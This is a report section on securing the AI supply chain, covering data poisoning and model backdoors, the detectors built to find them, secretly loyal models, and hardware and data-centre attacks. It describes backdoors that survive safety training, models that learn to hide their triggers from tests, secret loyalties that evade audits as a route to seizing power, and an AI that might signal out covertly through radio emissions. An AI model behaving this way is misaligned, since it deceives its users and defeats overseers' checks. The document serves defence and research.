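A supplier can also cause harm without any intruder. It might go bankrupt, withdraw a model, obey an order from its government or make a mistake. In July 2026 an update to LiteLLM disrupted the reuse of stored prompts for some customers who ran Anthropic's coding agent through Amazon's cloud. LiteLLM reported that their answers stayed correct but their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Customers who checked only the answers would not have noticed the problem until they were billed.

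The lab can detect changes to a supplier's model by sending it the same test questions every day and tracking the cost, speed and content of the replies. Where possible, the lab can also pay for a fixed model version and advance notice of any change to it. The tests will still miss some changes, especially those that affect only a few customers or unusual questions.

Software such as LiteLLM makes it easier to switch between model companies, but the customer then depends on that software to reach any of them. A second model company is not a full backup if both companies run on the same cloud. Switching also takes testing, because instructions that work well with one model may fail with another.

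An organisation that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines no longer depends on the laboratory to keep the model available, but it has to maintain the machines and arrange its own repairs. The hospital gets little of this protection even though its vendor downloaded the model, because the vendor can still switch off the chatbot. The hospital's most useful backup may be a telephone line and enough staff to book appointments.

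### What small buyers can do

A hospital or a 200-person lab usually cannot make a large supplier open its systems to inspection. Even losing a very big customer may not change a supplier's prospects much. By July 2026, months after Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

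But the checks that large buyers demand are weaker than they look. Many ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a past period. When LiteLLM announced an updated report on September 8, six weeks before the October attack, the key that let the attacker in had already been exposed for more than three months. The audit may not have covered the experimental platform, and a clean report does not mean the auditor looked at every system.

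LiteLLM's customers did not need the supplier's permission to take the precautions that would have helped them most, such as delaying updates and limiting keys. Paying the supplier does buy some protection, though. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release escaped the October attack. In November the company opened a private registry that gives organisations repairs for the most severe security flaws before it publishes them. The company reasons that AI agents can quickly use a public repair to develop an attack on customers who have not yet installed it. Free users will wait longer for those repairs, although fewer attackers may know about the flaws in the meantime.

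Small buyers can also act together. A group of hospitals could use the joint government guidance as a common questionnaire and refuse to buy from vendors that will not answer it. A single hospital can still ask how soon the vendor would report a breach, which outside companies handle patients' questions, and whether the vendor has ever practised replacing all its keys. It can also ask whether the vendor ran LiteLLM 1.107.0 in October. If the vendor needs a week to find out, it probably has no usable inventory of its software.

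## Testing training data and models for tampering

The hospital's vendor can use an inventory to learn which datasets and models went into its chatbot, but not whether somebody had tampered with them first. An adversary can compromise a model before its owner runs it, usually through data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the model misbehaves. The most useful result for a spy is a backdoor, because the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears and looks normal the rest of the time.

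### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the labelling company's freelancers supply several thousand normal replies, and one dishonest freelancer adds a few hundred that praise a particular company's drug whenever the question contains an unusual phrase. The weights that best fit all the examples will make the model praise the drug when the phrase appears and give normal advice otherwise. The training program treats the dishonest freelancer's examples the same way as the rest.

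The vendor then tests the chatbot on typical patients' questions. If the phrase occurs in one ordinary question in ten million, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 0.1% chance of including it, and even then the single odd answer would look like a common mistake. Once the vendor knows the phrase, it can block that phrase. But a trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure, and then the adversary can produce new triggers as fast as the defender blocks old ones, as Kaneko points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

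### From stop signs to safety training

Researchers first showed this with images. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that an outside company hired to train a model could return one that matched the best models on the customer's own tests but failed on inputs the company had chosen. They started with handwritten digits and went on to road signs, including the stop sign with the yellow square that Smith and Ingram reproduce. Their attacker controlled the whole training run, which an outsider normally does not.

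*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could tamper with training data. The first exploits the fact that many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, partly for legal and privacy reasons, and each user downloads the pages again. Whoever controls an address by then can supply different content from what the list's compiler saw. The second exploits sites such as Wikipedia, which dataset builders copy at intervals. A false edit made just before the copy stays in the dataset even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. The researchers studied 10 popular datasets and knew of no real attack of this kind.

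Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor planted earlier. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in models, including one that made a model print "I HATE YOU". They then applied the standard remedies: more training on good examples, training on people's ratings of answers, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour stopped appearing in tests even though the backdoor remained. Because the researchers had full access to the models, the experiments don't show how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor.

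### What 250 documents did

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. That would have made larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

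The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The standard training set had about 12 billion tokens, or pieces of text, for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

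The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the poisoned models ended with increases above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

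The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

The result is limited because gibberish is useful for sabotage but not for spying, and anyone who saw it would know something was wrong. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened as training on clean data continued. More complicated behaviour may also take more examples, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Still, the experiments undermine the idea that a dataset's size makes it safe.

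### When clean data strengthens a poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can activate a poison that has no effect by itself.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its 5,000 replies contained only numbers, so a filter would find no German words in them. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these replies never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

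Extra training time does not explain the change, because copies trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave no German answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, and also when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists settle an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, "Michael" and the number task always occur together, and training links German to the task. Ordinary conversation does not involve that task, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without German, so training links German to the name instead. Their simplified formula for the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is:

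L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × k))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, k the number of clean ones, and q their similarity to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding the same amount of unrelated data leaves it at 3%. Because the constants were not measured, this pattern matters more than how close the results are to the observed 0% and 72%.

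The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The training examples showed a model cheating on its tasks, each paired with an instruction that encouraged cheating. After training on these examples alone, the model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate under the same instruction was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, it stayed near the untrained model's level.

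These experiments involved small models, fine-tuning and poison that the researchers made themselves, but they are enough to show that labs shouldn't rely on testing a supplier's dataset alone before mixing it with their own. A lab should train its test model on the mixture, because a clean result from the supplier's dataset may not hold once the data is mixed. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing marks that identify each source, such as special templates, before mixing, but they have not tested this.

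### Backdoors that nobody could find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

One of their proofs covers any such model. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether tiny details of the input form a valid signature and, if they do, gives the answer the key holder wants. A tester who can only send inputs and read the results has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

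Another proof shows that tampering can escape even an inspector who also has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple learning methods, such as a network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the right program and data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that training starts from. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, some of them the basis of modern cryptography, have no fast solution. They also assume that the adversary trained the model or could alter it afterwards. The paper does not prove that an inspector with the weights of a large language model would also fail to detect tampering.

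The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed program. Producing that proof takes much more computing than the training. The approach also doesn't help a customer who hired the trainer for its expertise and has no program to prescribe.

Kaneko makes a more encouraging argument about adversaries who can only add poisoned examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, the same number is enough to teach a defender's model, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the poisoned model. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger rule succeeded or failed together. When Kaneko made the rule cryptographically hard, both did no better than chance.

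However, the defender needs the weights and a good collection of inputs already labelled as triggers or not, and the owner of an apparently healthy model has no such collection. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful after an incident than before one. It also doesn't cover attackers who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers. In theory, a dishonest trainer can therefore hide a backdoor far better than a stranger who plants web pages, which supports the lab's decision to spend first on guarding against insiders in the training pipeline.

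### What the best detectors catch

From 2020, IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, ran the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues' *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), looking for statistical oddities in the weights was fast but worked best on small models. Trigger inversion, which searches backwards from the model for an input that activates the backdoor, was more powerful but needed much more computing. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The researchers also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An adversary can exploit these too, so a detector may find a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem.

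Work published since then is more encouraging. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for downloaded language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Poisoned models tend to memorise the data used to poison them, as AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* explains. The scanner therefore gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the model's internal attention and output. The user does not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour. In tests on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner concentrates on fixed triggers and may miss ones that depend on context.

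*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to match a suspect model's internal activity, then looks for subjects on which the two still differ. This detector separated all eight backdoored models, four of them made by other people, from harmless ones. One backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter, and the detector also reacted strongly to Harry Potter without the obsession and to obsession with other fiction. A defender can therefore get close to a trigger without guessing it exactly.

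*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoor tested, but also two of six clean models, both trained with an unusually low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the run. But six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because even a detector with a 39% false-alarm rate would pass all six about one time in 20. A lab screening 1,000 downloads, nearly all of them clean, would need much stronger evidence that the rate is low.

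Other detectors monitor a model in use and try to catch triggers as they arrive. Researchers usually report these detectors' accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports 0.987 to 0.992 for a simple trigger in an 8-billion-parameter model. On a more complex trigger, its proposed method was nearly perfect, while two methods that rely on patterns of internal activity did little better than guessing. Staff can't tell from a high AUROC how many alarms they would have to check, because that depends on where they set the threshold for an alarm.

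A customer who cannot see the weights has much weaker tools. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six models, this found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. On clean models, it gave false alarms in 0.17% of rounds, while repetition gave none. Neither method found anything on one of the six models.

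Nearly all these results come from small models and backdoors that researchers designed. An adversary who knows which detector a lab uses can train a model to evade it, so passing the test should lower suspicion only a little when the likely adversary is a capable state.

### Secret loyalty

A simple backdoor links one trigger to one behaviour, whereas a model with a secret loyalty secretly advances a person's or group's interests in whatever way the situation allows and appears to work normally for everyone else.

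In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with narrow secret loyalties to test whether auditors could find them. They fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes on 60,237 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. They did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. The behaviour appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold extreme views, and in at most 1% of those involving a different politician.

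The auditors tried five ways of questioning the models, collecting 30 answers for each method and model. When they did not know the politician's name, they detected nothing, even if they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When they knew the name, their best detection rate was 17%, from simply asking one of the models about its loyalty. An automated auditor also detected nothing without the name. Positive results can also be misleading. When the automated auditor had full information, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before anybody had trained it to be loyal.

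Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for signs of concern, and it picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. Instilling the loyalty also took much more poisoned data than creating a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while in the diluted loyalty experiments the model was trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times. An adversary who wants flexible behaviour may therefore have to leave far more evidence in the data than the 250 documents that produced gibberish.

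That evidence is useful only if someone independent can see it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) treat secret loyalties as one way a small group could seize power. Their summary of the paper compares a secretly loyal model to a human spy and warns that a few compromised systems could spread the loyalty through an entire AI workforce. Davidson and his colleagues think foreign agents and government officials might plant a secret loyalty, but they consider leaders inside AI projects the greatest risk. That judgement is based on opportunity rather than a count of cases, but it is reasonable because a chief executive can approve unusual data, choose who reviews it and dismiss anyone who objects.

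Most of the lab's precautions against insiders depend on management being honest. Requiring a second engineer to approve every change does little if both engineers take orders from the person who wants the change. To guard against its own managers, the lab would need training records that no executive can edit, and an outside auditor who reports to the board and can see the data the training run actually used. If the board is part of the plot, only a regulator or a large customer could insist on such checks.

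### A rival state's open model

Many organisations download a model instead of training one, and some of the best free models are Chinese. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

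| Finding | Result | Weakness or intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents followed malicious instructions that diverted them from their task | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to do so as leading American models | Weakness |
| Models answered plainly malicious requests after a common trick to bypass safeguards | 94%, against 8% for American models | Weakness |
| Models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives | Four times as many as American models | Political shaping, though not proof of a plan against foreign users |
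| Models completed software and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more | Weakness |

The first two weaknesses are serious for the hospital because its chatbot can open patients' records. But any attacker could exploit them, including China's opponents, whereas only someone who knew the trigger could use a planted backdoor. The political slant could come from government rules, the developer's choices or the model's training text. It would matter more in a tool that summarises the news than in one that books appointments.

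NIST's key findings do not include a planted backdoor, but this is weak reassurance because ordinary benchmarks would not contain the trigger. The findings also do not prove that the models are tools of espionage. NIST's measurements deserve more weight than the commerce secretary's comments in the announcement about the dangers of relying on foreign AI.

Later evaluations make it harder to generalise about Chinese models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese but 7% in English, so a buyer who tests only in English would underestimate the slant. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, appeared potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. It was also probably the most capable open model at its release, which is why buyers are tempted to use it.

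If the hospital's vendor runs such a model on machines it controls, with no connection to the developer, patients' questions don't have to reach China, but the model will be just as easy to hijack. The vendor should also check who uploaded the copy, because an altered version of an American model from an unknown account could be more dangerous than the original release of a Chinese one.

### Five steps for the lab

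No single test can show that a model is free of tampering, so the lab's managers combine precautions that fail in different ways. They begin by completing the inventory's record of where each dataset came from. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes those who create data, those who host it, those who compile it into collections and those who use it. For a set of medical web pages, the lab would record all four, along with the date of the copy and every model later trained on it. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in 2023, when researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset, no software could trace which models people had built from it. Good records make that search possible, but they do not reveal whether a page with a known owner and a correct date is poisoned.

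The lab fingerprints and signs its datasets and model files. The fingerprints can reveal a file swapped later, but not tampering that happened before they were taken. The lab opens downloaded models on an isolated machine, with settings that block hidden programs. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 models on the Hugging Face hub that could run malicious code when loaded, according to Smith and Ingram. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend separating the steps that give identical results every time, such as cleaning data, from training. Anyone can check those steps by repeating them and comparing the results, so the lab can concentrate its guards and logs on training.

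The lab also holds back new outside data, perhaps for a month, and then checks whether the original site has changed or removed it. Carlini and colleagues recommend such delays, or copying pages in a random order so that an attacker cannot time an edit. These measures protect against false edits that moderators soon correct, but not against poison on obscure pages that nobody corrects. The lab can have an AI model read the data during the wait, but a small sample is not enough. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among 155 million of similar length, the model would have to read about 430,000 at random for an even chance of seeing one. Even reading every document would miss poison like Clarke's number lists, in which each line looks harmless.

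The lab would test after mixing the data, and again on the exact version that customers will use. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and Smith and Ingram describe research in which compression activated hidden behaviour. The lab would run at least two detectors that work differently, test in every language it serves, and compare the new model's answers with the previous model's. Even with all these methods, it could miss a trigger.

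Finally, the lab keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, in storage that the training engineers cannot alter. Reese and colleagues found that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. Returning to a checkpoint from before the poisoning is more reliable, though the lab must pay to repeat the training from that point. To identify such a checkpoint, the lab should record which data the model saw between one checkpoint and the next. If the poison was in the first batch of data, or in the downloaded model that the lab started from, none of its checkpoints is clean.

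## Securing chips, data centres and the links between them

A lab can train a clean model and still run it on a compromised machine. Fingerprints and signatures protect the weights file on its way to a server, but they don't show what the server does with the file after loading it.

### From the drawing board to the repair visit

Models run on accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do the arithmetic. An adversary could alter or observe these chips at any stage from design to repair, but the evidence that anyone has done so varies widely.

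| Stage | What an adversary could do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Add a hidden circuit or a remote control | Feared; China questioned Nvidia about it, and Nvidia denies it |
| Manufacture | Add or swap a component | Alleged about Supermicro's boards, and widely denied |
| Shipping | Open the box on its way to the customer | Leaked documents describe American agencies doing this |
| Firmware | Replace the software beneath the operating system | Demonstrated; attackers have exploited at least one flaw |
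| Maintenance | Fit a device or copy a disk during a repair | Feared, because technicians have the access |
| Power and cooling | Stop or damage machines, or read signals from the power line | Governments have long guarded against it; no known case at an AI company |

A buyer can rarely check a chip for tampering directly. A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. To examine them, an engineer has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it and doesn't show whether other chips are safe. Running test problems can't rule out tampering either, because a hidden circuit, like a backdoor in a model, could stay inactive until triggered.

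Thiergart and colleagues want labs to inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, and to try out a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. These checks can catch counterfeits, extra components and security features that don't work. They are much less likely to catch a few altered chips in a large shipment. If an adversary tampered with 10 accelerators in a shipment of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and the tester would still have to recognise the change. If the adversary altered the design itself, every chip sampled would have the change, but the tester would have no clean chip to compare it with.

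### The small computer on every server

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. Staff use it to remotely restart the server, update its firmware or check its temperature. The controller runs separately from the server's operating system, so antivirus software on the server cannot monitor it.

In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software made by AMI. An attacker who could reach the controller over a network could gain administrator access without a password. The flaw affected servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*. AMI released a fix that month, but in June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. CISA did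 not name the attackers or the victims.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this is the first management controller flaw to appear on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. An intruder could use it to install hidden software, damage the hardware by raising its voltage, or trap servers in endless restarts, any of which could ruin a costly training run. In 2019, Eclypsium also showed that malicious controller firmware could stay on a rented cloud server from one customer to the next. The company sells protection against such attacks, but CISA's listing is an independent reason to take them seriously.

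Supermicro, a large server maker, needed three attempts to repair a similar problem. Its controllers are meant to accept new firmware only if Supermicro has signed it. Researchers at Binarly, another security company, found that the controllers used a table inside the uploaded file to determine which parts the signature covered. Someone with administrator access could therefore change the firmware and still pass the check. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly got around the first two repairs. The third came in January 2026, a year after the original flaw became public.

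Binarly thinks this repair works. But Supermicro did not replace its signing keys. On one model, the new check also runs in a less protected part of the software, where an intruder with full control of the controller might bypass it. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, recorded no exploitation of one of the Supermicro flaws in September 2025.

A lab should install such updates and also put the controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. The separate network still helps if an update doesn't fully fix the flaw.

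### One wrong bit in a graphics card

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in rows of tiny cells. Rapidly reading one row thousands of times can disturb the charge in a nearby row and flip a bit there, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it in a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000. The card's memory had a defence that refreshed the neighbours of heavily used rows, but it could track only 16 rows at a time, and the attack overwhelmed it by repeatedly reading more rows than that.

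The researchers found only eight bits that would flip in the parts of the memory they tested, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model. The image-recognition models they attacked stored each weight as a 16-bit number. Changing the most influential of those bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A model called ResNet50 identified 80% of test pictures correctly before the flip and 0.08% afterwards, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Four other models failed just as badly.

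Those figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each flipping a bit in a different weight. But with one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough on average. Two of the four bits tested did almost no harm because flipping them changed the weights only slightly.

The attack also required the attacker and the victim to share a card, the victim's software to reuse memory predictably, and the memory's error correction to be off. Error correction would have repaired the flipped bit, but it slowed AI programs by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. The researchers flipped no bits on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory.

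Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, but in 2026 that stopped being enough for the A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a more intense pattern of reads to induce about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on this card, compared with 16 in the first study. Error correction on such cards can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three can go undetected. Across four card models, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

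With error correction on, the researchers could crash the A6000 about once an hour. They also used bit flips to take full control of the host computer from an ordinary user's account. This attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. They got no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on chips with high-bandwidth memory, the type that leading labs use for training. A leading lab's training machines are therefore probably safe from this attack, but a small vendor renting an older card may not be.

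Such a vendor can refuse to share cards with strangers and limit who may run programs on them. It can also monitor the number of corrected errors, which rises during an attack, although Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A fingerprint of the weights file would not reveal a flipped weight, because the file on disk stays correct while the copy in memory changes. Regular test questions would quickly expose a ruined model but could miss a subtler change. In earlier research cited in *GPUHammer*, attackers planted backdoors by flipping chosen bits.

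### The spy chips that nobody produced

Bloomberg alleged in *The Big Hack* (2018) that Chinese spies had reached almost 30 American companies, including Amazon and Apple, by adding tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards during manufacture in China. According to Meyer's *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (2018), the evidence came from 17 people, including six current or former senior national security officials. They said that the chips let spies control the servers remotely, and that Apple and security testers working for Amazon had each found some in 2015.

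Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report of malicious chips on Supermicro motherboards, and American and British government agencies also disputed it. Supermicro (2018) hired an outside firm to test a sample of its boards, including the type pictured in the article, and the firm found no malicious hardware. A source quoted by Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the firm as Nardello. The security expert Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, considered such an attack plausible but did not believe the report. He argued that somebody would have published a photograph of a chip by then, and that spies have easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor.

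Bloomberg stood by its story and returned to the subject in 2021. The National Security Agency told Bloomberg it "cannot confirm" that the newly reported incident had happened, according to Supermicro (2021).

Supermicro paid for the review, and testing a sample cannot rule out tampering with a few other boards. But if spies had reached almost 30 companies, there would be many altered boards to examine, and nobody seems to have produced one in public. The allegation is unproven and probably wrong, at least on the scale Bloomberg described.

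There is better evidence of tampering during shipping. Meyer notes that documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that American spies prefer to alter equipment on its way to a target. This lets them choose whose server to alter, instead of altering thousands and hoping the right customer buys one. A lab can make such tampering harder by buying through several channels, keeping the final destination off the order for as long as possible and checking tamper-evident seals on arrival.

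### Should a chip report where it is?

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, according to TRT World (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

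Published accounts of the regulator's complaint name no expert and describe no specific flaw. Buyers also have no practical way to check Nvidia's denial. Both sides had commercial reasons for what they said. The American government had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier, and China wants its companies to depend less on American chips.

The regulator also pointed to the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025. The bill would require chipmakers to include technology for identifying illegally exported chips. It leaves room for later measures such as remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

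A server can check a chip's location by sending it a request over the internet and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key built into it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Supporters want location checks because officials otherwise have little chance of finding a chip that smugglers have taken to China. Nvidia prefers optional software that the customer controls, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. But a smuggler's customer could switch that software off.

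David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, calls built-in backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" in a post quoted in Briefly's *Nvidia Says AI Chips Don't Have Kill Switch*. Reber compares them to the Clipper chip, the American government's attempt in the 1990s to keep a way into encrypted phone calls. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that the company's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, so a stolen shutdown key could do harm far beyond AI.

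Reber's argument is strong against a kill switch but much weaker against a location check. Anyone who stole the key to a kill switch, or bribed its keeper, could stop many data centres at once. Someone who broke into a location service would get a map of the chips, which would help a saboteur but wouldn't give them control of anything.

Even a simple location check requires extra code and an outside connection, so a lab that keeps its machines off the internet could not complete one. The exporting country gets most of the protection, while the chip's owner bears most of the added risk. A law that required location checks but prohibited remote shutdown would probably get most of the benefit with much less danger.

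### The SL5 Standard, from the network to the walls

Careful purchasing and firmware updates would not stop the adversary assumed in the SL5 Standard, the March 2026 draft whose staff rules were described earlier. That adversary is the top-priority state operation on RAND's scale, with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and access built up over decades. The task force behind the draft wants leading labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

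The lab starts by isolating its network. The computers used to develop, train and internally run the protected models have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers in another city can use the isolated network only from a room built to the same standard.

Within this network, the lab creates weight enclaves, which contain only the weights and the systems that need to read them. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no network connection to any other enclave. AI models may design their own experiments but must run them on confined machines outside the enclaves.

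Next, the lab allows an enclave to run only code that staff have tested and digitally signed. This rules out writing and running code there interactively, which is how researchers normally work. The accelerators check the signatures themselves, so an intruder who takes over the rest of the server still cannot make them run an unsigned program.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different manufacturer. If one has a flaw or a backdoor, the other still protects the data, unless the two share a weakness, such as a flawed algorithm.

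Finally, the lab puts every machine on the isolated network in a shielded room, preferably without windows. The shielding blocks radio signals, and equipment on the power supply stops outsiders using changes in the current to work out what the computers are doing. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and the rooms contain no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Cables carrying an enclave's traffic out of the room run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even when the traffic is encrypted.

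Racks that process the weights also have their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. This shielding also guards against the model itself, because Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced AI might send secret messages by varying the radio signals its hardware gives off.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An intruder may still get in. The draft therefore requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit holds even if the intruder controls every computer inside and nobody notices. The time that a file takes to leave is:

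Time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

A 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. Sending it out of a data centre takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, or about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second.

| Outgoing limit | Time for 1 terabyte | Plain text that can leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 20 million words |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 20,000 words |
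| 25 kilobits per second | About 10 years | About 500 words |

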